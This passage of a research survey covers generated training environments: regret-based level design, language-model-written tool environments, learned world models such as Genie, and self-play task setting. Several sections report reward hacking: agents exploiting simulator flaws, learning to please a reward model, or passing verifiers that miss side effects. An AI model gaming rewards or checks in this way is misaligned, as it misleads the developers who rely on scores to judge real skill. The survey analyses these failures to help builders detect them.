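ACCEL's agents reached the goal 53% of the time in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training. Agents trained with replay alone reached it 25% of the time, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which is enough to solve mazes of this kind, so the result may reflect that one strategy more than general navigation skill.

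Parker-Holder and colleagues also used POET's walker. ACCEL produced terrains of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulated steps, and ran on a single graphics card. But POET aims to train a specialist for each terrain, while ACCEL aims to train one walker for all of them. On randomly drawn terrains from the hardest class, ACCEL's walker succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for a walker trained with replay alone.

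### When the worst regret can't fall

Reaching the equilibrium can itself be a problem, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm and nothing to indicate which. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its average return is 0, while a policy that went straight to the goal would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and further training cannot reduce it.

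Now suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will build T-mazes forever. An agent that had never solved an ordinary maze would still have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, works in rounds, first training the agent on the levels with the highest regret for long enough that progress should have stopped. It then keeps the agent's behaviour in those situations fixed and looks for the highest regret among levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. Each round can lower the worst regret on the remaining levels without raising it on those already covered.

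In one experiment the agent picks one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The generator can hide the answer, which multiplies these rewards by 10. Guessing then averages about −9.7 when 10 was possible, a regret of about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret can't exceed 2, so under ordinary regret training the generator almost always hides it. The resulting agent guessed even when it could see the answer, while ReMiDi's agent chose correctly whenever the answer was visible.

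The gap was also large for simulated robots. When the generator could choose between walking tasks and unsolvable guessing tasks, a four-legged robot called Ant scored 257 at walking with ReMiDi and −50 with ordinary regret-based replay.

These experiments were designed to trigger stalling, and they used exact regret, which is rarely available. Beukman and colleagues say that stalling hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because rough estimates of regret hide it. Better estimates could make it more common. ReMiDi also has to determine whether an agent's observations could have come from an earlier level, which would be hard in a complex environment.

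### Building the level as the agent explores

In a large random maze with a key and a locked door, the agent can usually walk around the door, so few of these mazes teach it to fetch the key. For this reason, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, January 2026) returned to a trained generator.

The DEGen method starts with an empty maze and generates each part only when the agent is about to see it. The generator can then receive a reward after each stretch of the agent's walk, instead of one reward for the whole maze. These rewards also don't depend on parts of the maze that the agent never visits.

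Mead and colleagues also propose a new estimate of regret that measures lost opportunities. Say an agent's predicted return is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 when the key comes into view, and 0.2 after the agent wanders off. Leaving out discounting, the estimate for this stretch is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the agent was once in a position with a predicted return of 0.8. The full method averages over many such stretches. Because the predictions may be too optimistic, a level that the agent has never solved scores 0.

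In ordinary mazes, DEGen did about as well as replay and ACCEL, and far better than a generator that built the whole maze first. In mazes with keys and doors, it beat every other method, including sampling by learnability, which did poorly. All agents did worse when they trained on mazes of 17 by 17 or 21 by 21 squares instead of 13 by 13, but DEGen's lead grew.

Those comparisons used the same number of agent updates for each method, but DEGen took about four times as long to train, so replay may still be the better choice for small environments. DEGen also requires information about which settings affect what the agent is about to see. That is easy to get in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or for a real robot.

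### Outside the space of levels

The minimax regret guarantee covers only the levels that the generator can build. Jiang hopes that these methods will let agents trained in simulators work in the real world, provided the design space is expressive enough. If a driving simulator has no setting for ice, low worst-case regret on its dry roads does not guarantee low regret on icy ones.

The theorem doesn't predict how well agents will do on obstacles missing from their training, and they can do much worse on them. In one ACCEL experiment, walkers trained on stumps, gaps and rough ground but never on stairs. They solved 44% of test terrains with stumps, 61% with gaps and 73% with rough ground, but only 12% with stairs. Walkers trained with replay alone solved 2% of the terrains with stairs, so ACCEL's training did carry over a little.

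The guarantee also applies only under the simulator's own physics and rewards, including any flaws in them. If seekers can find hiders faster by surfing on a box, an agent that doesn't surf falls short of the best achievable return and so has regret. A generator trained to maximize regret would then build levels in which the agent practises exploiting the flaw. Low regret in training also doesn't show which goal the agent has learned to pursue.

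Even within the space of levels, a developer can't easily tell whether training has reached an equilibrium, and the T-maze shows that the guaranteed limit on regret may be too loose to be useful. Minimax regret makes most sense when a developer can list the conditions that might occur but doesn't know how often each will. Dennis and colleagues accept that it may be unnecessary when the developer has an accurate model of the conditions the agent will face. Developers need separate tests for conditions that nobody thought to include, because the theorem doesn't cover them.

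## Having a language model write environments as code

A language model that writes the code for a driving simulator can add icy roads, even if the designers left them out. It can also make mistakes in the physics and the reward. PAIRED's generator couldn't make those mistakes because people had already written both.

Some of the generators in this section receive the learner's results before writing the next environment, but their weights all stay fixed, unlike those of SPADE's designer.

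### From settings to programs

In a music service environment, an agent might manage someone's playlists. If people build the environment by hand, a generator might choose how many songs and playlists there are. A language model that writes the service from scratch has to supply the state (a database of users, songs and playlists), the tools (functions the agent can call, such as one that creates a playlist), the transition rules (the code behind each tool) and the verifier. People often set one rule for turning the verifier's decision into a reward and use it in all environments.

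### Agent World Model from start to finish

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build the 1,000 environments of Agent World Model, one of which imitates Spotify.

GPT-5 is given the names of 100 popular websites as examples and comes up with more services, some real and some invented, such as "ClinicPaws Veterinary Practice Suite". A filter keeps services where users mainly create, look up, change and delete records. It rejects news sites and search engines, because a model can make up a plausible order history but not a useful archive of journalism.

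GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each service, before the service exists. The tasks serve as requirements, much as they would for a human software team. One Spotify task is to find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and add it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The database therefore needs tables for songs, artists and playlists, and the sample data has to include that song and playlist.

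GPT-5 then writes the tools, starting with a specification of each one, because in early trials it produced inconsistent tools when it went straight to the code. The finished Spotify environment has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of Python. The agent calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software.

Finally, GPT-5 writes a verifier for each task. The verifier for the Spotify task compares the songs in "Driving Vibes" before and after the agent's attempt, using a copy of the database from each point, and reports whether "Blinding Lights" was added. It doesn't check any other playlist, so the report would be the same if the agent had deleted one.

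If a component crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to GPT-5 and asks for a corrected version, up to five times. If the errors persist, the pipeline keeps the best version and moves on. More than 85% of components worked the first time.

| Stage | What GPT-5 writes | Automatic test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of the service | Nothing to run; a model filters out unsuitable services and a program removes near-duplicates | The real service may work differently |
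| Tasks | Ten user requests | None | A request may be ambiguous |
| Database | Tables and sample records | A program runs every statement and accepts up to 10% errors | A record that a task needs may be missing |
| Tools | A specification and about 2,000 lines of code | A program starts the service and asks for its list of tools | A tool may run without errors and do the wrong thing |
| Verifier | Code that compares the databases, and written criteria for success | It first matters when an agent attempts the task | It may check the wrong record or miss a side effect |

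Nobody has to read what GPT-5 wrote at any stage. The 1,000 environments contain about two million lines of code, and reading them all would bring back the human labor that generating them was meant to avoid. The process cost well under a dollar per environment, compared with about $20,000 for one of the hand-built website copies that SemiAnalysis described. Those copies have pages to click on, though, while Agent World Model's services consist only of tools.

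### Bugs that don't crash

The automatic repairs fix code that fails to run, but they can miss bugs in code that does run, such as a playlist tool that adds each song twice. Wang and colleagues had two language models review 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83. Most of these bugs affected only a few tools or unusual requests, but GPT-5.1 classified 14% of tasks as impossible to complete because of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 11.5% that way.

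People also inspected some of the bugs and attributed 44% of those to inputs the code didn't handle, such as missing values. The instructions to GPT-5 probably contributed, because they forbid error handling and nearly all input checking.

Impossible tasks are hard to tell apart from difficult ones. An 8-billion-parameter learner never solved 23.7% of its training tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if the reviewers' estimates are right, about half of the unsolved tasks could be broken.

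Imperfect environments are also why a language model makes the final judgment of success. In one case, the agent tried to create a routine, but the database looked the same before and after, so code alone would have recorded a failure. The judge could determine from the agent's actions that the task was complete. In another case, the agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to it. Every call appeared to succeed, and only the database showed that the event the user meant was unchanged.

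### Training on the result

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on 526 of the environments. At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 1,024 copies of the environments ran at once, each with its own database. The reward was 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one, and 0 for anything else, except that a badly formed tool call ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

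This penalty shortened the average attempt by about 27%, but it probably also made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at resisting hallucination. The rules treated declining to use a tool as an error, and the model's score on a test of that ability fell from 76.4 to 70.8. People designed this rule, so reading every generated environment wouldn't have revealed the problem.

On the whole, training helped. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests whether models call functions correctly, and from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A smaller model got much worse when trained on only ten of the environments, but did far better when trained on 100 instead, and better still with 526.

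### Four pipelines compared

Agent World Model needs almost no source material, whereas *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from existing tasks. Given a request to change a flight, for example, a language model infers what kind of booking system the request belongs to and writes that system as a Python program. A testing agent then makes 100 calls to the system's tools, including deliberately bad ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second agent reads the code and checks whether each result is right, and the pipeline discards any environment that passes fewer than 85% of these tests. This testing is a better check than seeing whether the program starts, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the cost of roughly $1 per environment.

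*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes more from the real world. Its topics come from descriptions of real MCP services, documentation of other tools, and companies' product plans. A research agent searches the web for data on each topic, and a coding agent writes tools for working with the data and tests for each tool. A tool only has to pass more than half of its tests. The check on tasks is stricter, since an agent must solve each one at least twice in five attempts. This removes most impossible tasks, but also any that are too hard for that agent.

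*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes an agent that builds an environment and its tools, then writes a task, a solution and a verification function. The agent repeatedly makes the task harder, updating the solution and the verification function each time. If the existing tools aren't enough to solve the harder version, the agent adds new ones.

| Pipeline | Environments | Source material | Verifier | Qwen3-8B before and after training, in the developers' own tests |
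|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 100 website names | A language model that sees the results of database checks | BFCLv3: 53.8 to 65.9; τ²-bench: 26.4 to 33.5; MCP-Universe: 6.7 to 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | Two existing sets of tasks | Code that checks the final state; the reward is the share of checks passed | BFCLv3, multi-turn part only: 28.9 to 41.9; Tau-Bench: 38.2 to 44.8; ACEBench-Agent: 60.0 to 72.5 |
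| Agent-World | 1,978 | Descriptions of real tools and products, with data from the web | Code for some tasks, a language model with a marking scheme for others | BFCL V4: 40.4 to 51.4; τ²-bench: 26.2 to 54.6; MCP-Mark: 2.4 to 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 | An agent assembles the environment | Verification functions in code | None; DeepSeek trained its own, far larger model |

The pipelines can't be ranked fairly by the last column, because they were trained differently and tested on different benchmarks, some of which have similar names. Agent World Model trained its learners with reinforcement learning alone. EnvScaler's learners first imitated about 9,000 attempts by a larger Qwen3 model, and Agent-World's imitated 40,000 by a ByteDance model, so part of their gains came from copying a stronger model. For EnvScaler, imitation alone raised the multi-turn score by 8.1 points, reinforcement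 learning alone by 8.7, and the two together by 13.0.

The table also differs from the published results in one figure, Agent-World's τ²-bench average, which is 54.6 here instead of 61.8. Dong and colleagues averaged only Agent-World's shop and telephone scores. The 54.6 includes its airline score too, as their averages for the other 8-billion-parameter models do.

The research groups also tested one another's models, with conflicting results. On BFCLv3, Wang and colleagues measured 36.8 for EnvScaler's model and 65.9 for Agent World Model's. On the newer BFCL V4, Dong and colleagues measured 47.6 for EnvScaler's model and 40.0 for Agent World Model's, which was slightly below the untrained Qwen3. Five of EnvScaler's six authors also worked on Agent-World, so neither comparison was independent.

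The most likely explanation is the format of the tests. Agent World Model's learners always practise with two functions, one that lists the available tools and one that calls a tool by name, and Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to this format. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 59.6 on one group of simple function calls in this format and 90.2 on the group of the same name in Agent-World's tests. Training raised the first score to 80.4 but left the second at 90.2. Much of the improvement on BFCLv3 probably came from practice with an unfamiliar format.

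The improvement on τ²-bench is more convincing because both groups found similar gains, 7 points for Wang and colleagues and 8 for Dong and colleagues.

Adding environments also helped in the other projects, though the gains got smaller as the number grew. EnvScaler's learners improved most over the first 20 environments. In Agent-World, the average score across four test areas rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, but it rose more slowly after the first 500.

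### Choosing what to write next

A program that accepts every environment that runs and has the right difficulty may collect hundreds of versions of the same game, which would make a poor curriculum. OMNI-EPIC (2024), whose authors include Clune, addresses this by using what language models have learned about what people find interesting. An earlier system, OMNI, had a model pick tasks on that basis. OMNI-EPIC also has the model write the environments as programs.

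Mitsides and colleagues argue that each environment this produces is new and learnable, but that the sequence doesn't progress toward any particular goal. Two of the three also worked on OMNI-EPIC. Their own system, DiCode, aims to train an agent to play Craftax well, so its language model has to predict which level would bring the agent closer to that goal.

DiCode gives the model an earlier level, the agent's success rate on it, and the agent's results in the full game. The model describes a new level in words and then writes it as code. It can change where things are, what the agent carries, how combat works and what counts as success. The agent plays a short stretch of each new level, and DiCode throws away any that crash, because repairing them wasn't worthwhile.

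One early level taught the agent to make iron armour by providing the workstations and placing the materials nearby. Once the agent could do this, the language model wrote a version without that help and with a larger goal. Agents trained this way made iron armour in 47% of full games, compared with 15% for the best rival method, and reached the second dungeon floor in 32%, compared with 9%.

Craftax gives small rewards for simple things like eating, and agents tended to collect those and ignore the level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent hadn't pursued the goal. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the full game.

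In further experiments, when the model could set goals but not change the world, the average return in the full game fell from 48.6 to 42.8, close to the 41.6 that agents reached without any curriculum. When it could change everything but did not receive an earlier level or any results, the return was 41.1, so writing levels without feedback did not help. Curricula designed by smaller language models also led to lower returns, 45.9 and 44.4.

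DiCode still depends on people, because the model can change Craftax's rules only through an interface that somebody wrote, and a new game would need a new interface.

Agent-World makes a similar judgement for office-style tasks. A diagnosis agent studies the learner's failures on fresh tasks, picks out the environments where the learner is weakest and writes guidelines for new training tasks. After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter learner's score on database tasks in MCP-Mark rose from 29.5 to 38.1. The learner also trained for longer, so the diagnosis may account for only part of the gain.

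### Letting a language model play the environment

Wang and colleagues rejected the alternative of having a language model make up the result of each tool call, which is quicker to set up and covers a wider range of environments. *SynthTools* (2025) presents 6,800 such environments from 100 fields, with nearly 74,000 tools left after a filter removed those the model couldn't imitate reliably. A language model can also simulate a news site or a search engine, both of which Agent World Model leaves out.

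An environment simulated by a language model is less consistent than one written as code. If the agent adds a song to a playlist and asks for the playlist 15 calls later, a program reads it from the database, while a language model has to work it out from the conversation so far. Simulation also costs more. At Agent World Model's scale of 1,024 attempts per training step, with up to 20 turns each, simulating the environments could take about 20,000 model calls per step. Environments written as code need model calls only to judge success, at most 1,024 per step, which cost about $1.80.

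Environments written as code can still be unrealistic. Agent World Model's songs, orders and prices are also invented, but they stay the same from one call to the next. Agent-World's data comes from the web, which should make it more realistic, although a language model still wrote the rules for changing it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that generated business rules may differ from those of real systems, and that their environments leave out slow responses and network problems.

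The most direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained the same learners on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 playing the environment. They also tried three kinds of verifier in the code-run version. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter learner:

| Environment and verifier | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 plays the environment | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
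| Code; a language model judges from the agent's actions | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| Code; only code judges | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| Code; a language model judges with the database checks | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the code-run version's advantage to the consistency of code. But it did not clearly beat the simulated version when its judge had no database checks. With the 14-billion-parameter learner, the two were within about two points of each other on BFCLv3 and practically equal on the other benchmarks. The main benefit of a real database may therefore be that it gives the verifier a reliable record to check.

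An environment is better written as code when success means a particular change in stored records, as with orders and bookings. Simulating it with a language model makes more sense when it mainly produces text, such as a customer's replies. EnvScaler combines the two approaches by having a language model play the user in some of its tasks.

### What laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek has described its use of generated environments in two technical reports. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the 1,827 general environments came with 4,417 tasks. DeepSeek also built tens of thousands of programming environments from real bug reports and fixes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For these, the model got the old software running, but the problems came from people. Fully invented environments were therefore a small part of DeepSeek's total.

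*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a later version of the process, in which DeepSeek collects complaints and examples of failures from its own employees and turns them into environments based on real work. For programming tasks, one agent prepares the software and the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. Finally, an inspection agent reviews the environment and the attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to earn the reward without doing the work.

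Other Chinese companies have published related research. Wang and colleagues cite an Alibaba pipeline that produces examples for models to imitate, and ByteDance staff worked on Agent-World. Agent-World trained Alibaba's open-weight models, so it isn't evidence of how ByteDance trains its own models.

Outsiders can't examine most of this work. Wang and colleagues note that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had released its pipeline or environments. This was one of their reasons for publishing Agent World Model. It is also harder to judge how good the generated tasks are than to check whether they run. Li and colleagues find that researchers have well-established ways to test whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure how varied, complex or realistic environments are.

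## Using a learned simulator as the training world

Code can represent a playlist exactly, but coding a realistic forest or a crowded shop takes far more work. A learned simulator, also called a *world model*, can imitate such places because it learns from video. A starting image or description serves as reset(), and each predicted frame serves as step().

If xₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ is the agent's action, the model estimates

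p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next frame given the frames and actions so far. It draws one frame from this distribution, adds it to the history, and repeats the process after the next action. Before long the recent history consists entirely of the model's own predictions, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

### How Genie inferred actions

Most videos on the internet show what happened in a game but not which buttons the player pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, worked around this with 30,000 hours of video of 2D platform games. They trained a pair of networks together:

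1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes.
2. A decoder gets the earlier frames and the code, and tries to reconstruct the next frame.

The decoder already has the earlier frames, so the code helps only if it adds information they don't contain. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training pushes them towards the most important change, which in a platform game is often the character's movement. A separate network learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. When people play, they choose the code themselves and learn by trial and error which one means "jump". That code keeps its meaning in other scenes.

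To test the codes, Bruce and colleagues used them to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, and trained a policy to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples linking codes to real buttons, this policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's button presses. But no agent trained inside Genie's worlds in this test. Genie's memory was limited to 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, and it produced about one frame per second.

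### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

| Model | Starting point | Control | Duration or memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | An image | Eight inferred actions | 16 frames of memory | About 1 frame per second |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | An image | Keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute; mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the examples | Real time only at lower quality |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | A text description | Navigation and typed events | A few minutes, with visual memory of up to one minute | 24 frames per second |
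| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or an image | Navigation and typed changes to events, camera and sound | About a minute of interaction | Real time |

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could redraw parts of a 3D world after they had been out of view. The model could also start several attempts from the same frame, which would let an agent compare the results of different actions. In the outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing, and a snowboarder starts doing parkour instead of snowboarding.

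Genie 3 lets a user change the weather or add a character by typing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest that such changes could prepare agents for unexpected situations.

Genie 4 uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to help keep the simulation coherent, but its sessions are shorter than Genie 3's. Rivas and Kumar announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November 2026 (*Genie 4 is now available*, 2026), and developers got access a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). In one robotics demonstration, a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. Hadsell and colleagues list agent training among Genie 4's future applications, so the results below come from Genie 3.

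### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, built on a small Gemini model, that watches a screen and sends keyboard and mouse commands. It first learned from research simulators and commercial video games, mostly by imitating people. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) then had it improve through its own attempts, with other Gemini models serving as task setter and reward model. The task setter proposes something the agent can probably do in the current scene. The reward model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's judgements on a small set of attempts.

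The first test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The agent initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. But these scores came from the same reward model used to train the agent. A second experiment, which included the task setter, gives better evidence because the game's own rules determine whether a player can build a shelter. With people giving it instructions, the trained agent got far enough to build one within an hour.

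In the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained SIMA 2 in urban worlds and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or, in the test worlds, a red mushroom. The team doesn't say in the main text whether people or Gemini wrote these tasks. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the trained agent did better than the original on most test tasks.

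The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary example, which seems right. Gemini appears to have scored the agent on both sets of tasks, and Genie 3 generated the worlds for both. An agent might therefore improve on both sets by learning what Gemini scores highly, or how to handle Genie 3's peculiarities, without getting better at finding things in a real forest.

### Choosing which moments to imagine

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied prioritised level replay to a world model, so that the agent would train on the most useful imagined experience. They recorded a million steps of each of seven Procgen games, across 200 levels. The recordings mixed play by expert agents, half-trained agents and agents acting at random.

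Güzel and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to predict each frame from the previous four frames and actions. They trained other networks to predict the reward and whether the episode had ended. They then froze all these networks and trained an agent entirely on their predictions.

Here a "level" is a recorded starting frame and a number of steps to imagine from it, between 5 and 22. Half the time, the program picks both at random. Otherwise it replays a start that scored well earlier. The score is closely related to positive value loss, the noisy estimate of regret that ACCEL uses.

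The table gives average returns on new levels of the real games, over three training runs. The second column gives the best result in each game among six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random starts and lengths | World model with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
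| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random selection, training in the world model was hardly better than learning from the recordings directly. The averages across the seven games are 4.03 and 3.97. Replay raised the average to 4.99, so almost all of the advantage depended on choosing what to imagine. (The paper's text gives the improvement over the best other method in Maze as 35%, but these scores make it 25%.)

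The method still needed the real games, because the expert recordings came from agents that had already trained in them, and testing whether the imagined practice had worked was only possible there. A builder without a simulator would need to get recordings of skilled behaviour from somewhere else.

### What a builder has to check

Drift limits how long an attempt can last. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that matters, such as a key disappearing. A 22-step attempt then has a 98% chance of avoiding such errors (0.999²²), but a one-minute attempt at 24 frames per second, or 1,440 frames, has a 24% chance. Real errors aren't independent, because each one can cause others. Hadsell and colleagues warn that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can change over time, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around.

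*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes one remedy, which is to simulate only a few steps from real recorded states. Güzel and colleagues do much the same. This helps with a short task such as jumping over a gap, but is less suitable for one that takes several minutes.

A builder can check a world model's physics by replaying recorded actions in it and comparing the result with what really happened. *Rollback* (2026) did this with eight failed attempts by a real robot to extract a block, running each one five times. Its reward model classified none of the 40 imagined failures as a success. A reward model that always reported failure would also have passed this test, so a builder should replay successes too. In another task, tabletop curling, prediction errors could change the score of an imagined shot and so teach the policy the wrong lesson.

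Neither Genie 3 nor Genie 4 can accurately model complex interactions between several independent agents, so they are unsuitable for training agents on most games like hide and seek.

Success is also hard to confirm. In ordinary games, the SIMA Team judged attempts by reading the program's internal state where possible. Elsewhere it mostly detected messages on the screen, which for many tasks had to stay there for several seconds. When neither method worked, five people rated each video.

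A Genie world has no internal record that an agent has picked up a lollipop. Reading text on the screen is unreliable, because Genie often produces legible text only if it was in the original description. Human raters or another model therefore have to judge whether the agent succeeded. A builder who uses a model to score millions of attempts should at least have people rate a sample, including attempts from late in training, when the agent has had the most practice at getting high scores from the model.

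### Exploiting the simulator's errors

Even a rare error in the simulator can matter, because training makes the agent repeat whatever earns reward. In Oasis, where looking up at the sky could move the player to a new place, an agent rewarded for reaching distant places might learn to look up instead of walking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this problem. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π in the real world and Ĵ(π) its average return in the learned simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

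J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, the simulator ranks the worse policy higher. Say a robot can carry a cup across a room or throw it:

| | Carry the cup | Throw the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Real return | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Return in simulator A | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Return in simulator B | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Simulator A is wrong about both policies but still ranks carrying above throwing. Simulator B is exactly right about carrying but ranks throwing higher, so an agent trained in it will learn to throw cups. Simulator B might make this mistake if the recordings it learned from contained hardly any broken cups. Average prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to train in.

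The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. If the agent's choices can also depend on the time step, for example, the simulator must rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or unless either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same return. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the badly ranked pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding exploitation in a looser sense, which is another reason to keep imagined attempts short.

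*GroundedDream* (2026) measured the kind of error that makes exploitation possible. The researchers took versions of a robot policy from different stages of training and ran them in several world models and a conventional simulator, from matching starting positions. Two of the world models consistently overestimated how often the robot would succeed, especially for the weaker versions, so good and bad policies looked more alike than they were. The researchers note that a world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still overestimate success when a policy does something different. The paper's own model came closer to the simulator's results on all three tasks. The experiment only scored existing policies, so it did not measure how much an agent would gain by training to exploit these errors.

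One defence is to keep collecting real experience with the latest policy and retraining the world model on it, as a system called DayDreamer does with physical robots. If throwing cups looks good in the simulator, the robot will soon throw a real one, and the recording will help correct the prediction. A frozen world model like the one Güzel and colleagues used doesn't get such corrections.

### Compared with rules and written code

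| | Rule-built levels | Environments a language model writes as code | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another world | Almost nothing once the generator exists | About $1 or less in published pipelines | A prompt or starting frame, after someone has trained the world model |
| Cost of running it | Very low; Procgen runs thousands of steps per second on one processor core | Usually low, plus a model's judgement where code can't decide | High, because a neural network has to generate every frame |
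| Realism | Limited to what the designers included | Good for records and procedures, though the rules may be wrong | Good for appearance and everyday motion, but unreliable over time |
| Inspection | People can read the rules | People can read the code, though they may not | People can only watch what happens |
| Confirming success | Exact | Exact for changes to stored records | Human raters or another model |

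The difference in the computation needed can be large even for simple games. Güzel and colleagues trained each agent for five million steps, which took about four days on one graphics card, or roughly 14 steps per second including learning time.

For mazes and office software, a learned simulator therefore adds cost and uncertainty for little benefit. It makes more sense for short visual tasks whose outcome a person can judge at a glance, such as finding a doorway in an unfamiliar street. If success depends on something the camera can't show, such as whether a door is locked, a builder can store that fact in ordinary code and use the neural network only for the images, as AgentGarten does.

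## Training one model to set and solve its own tasks

Pipelines such as Agent World Model and EnvScaler use a language model to write environments, but training never changes the model that writes them. A developer can instead train one model both to set tasks and to solve them. As the model gets better at solving, it stops earning reward for setting its old tasks, so training pushes it to write new ones.

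### From PowerPlay to language models

Liu and colleagues, who built SPADE, trace the idea to two earlier proposals. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) was a single system that would keep inventing tasks at the limit of its abilities and modify itself to solve them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017) proposed asymmetric self-play, in which one agent set challenges for another. Recent projects apply these ideas to language models.

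### Absolute Zero and answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to set and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle leaves out one part of a program's behaviour. For a program that sorts lists, the solver might have to:

- predict the output from the program and the input [3, 1, 2] (deduction);
- find an input that makes the program output [1, 2, 3] (abduction);
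- write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs (induction).

In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output, so the model can set a puzzle without working out the answer itself. The training loop discards programs that have syntax errors, look unsafe or give different outputs on different runs.

The generator's reward for a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on it. For example, the reward is 0.75 if the solver gets the puzzle right a quarter of the time. But if the solver never gets it right, the reward is 0.

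The first program simply returned its input unchanged. The model went on to get better overall results in maths and coding than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples.

### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a model to write maths questions and another to solve them. Python can't supply the answers because the questions are written in ordinary language, so the solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer counts as correct.

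If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the generator earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. Suppose seven of the ten answers agree. The first part is then 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If near-copies of the question make up a quarter of the batch, the penalty is 0.25 and the reward is 0.35. The generator then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

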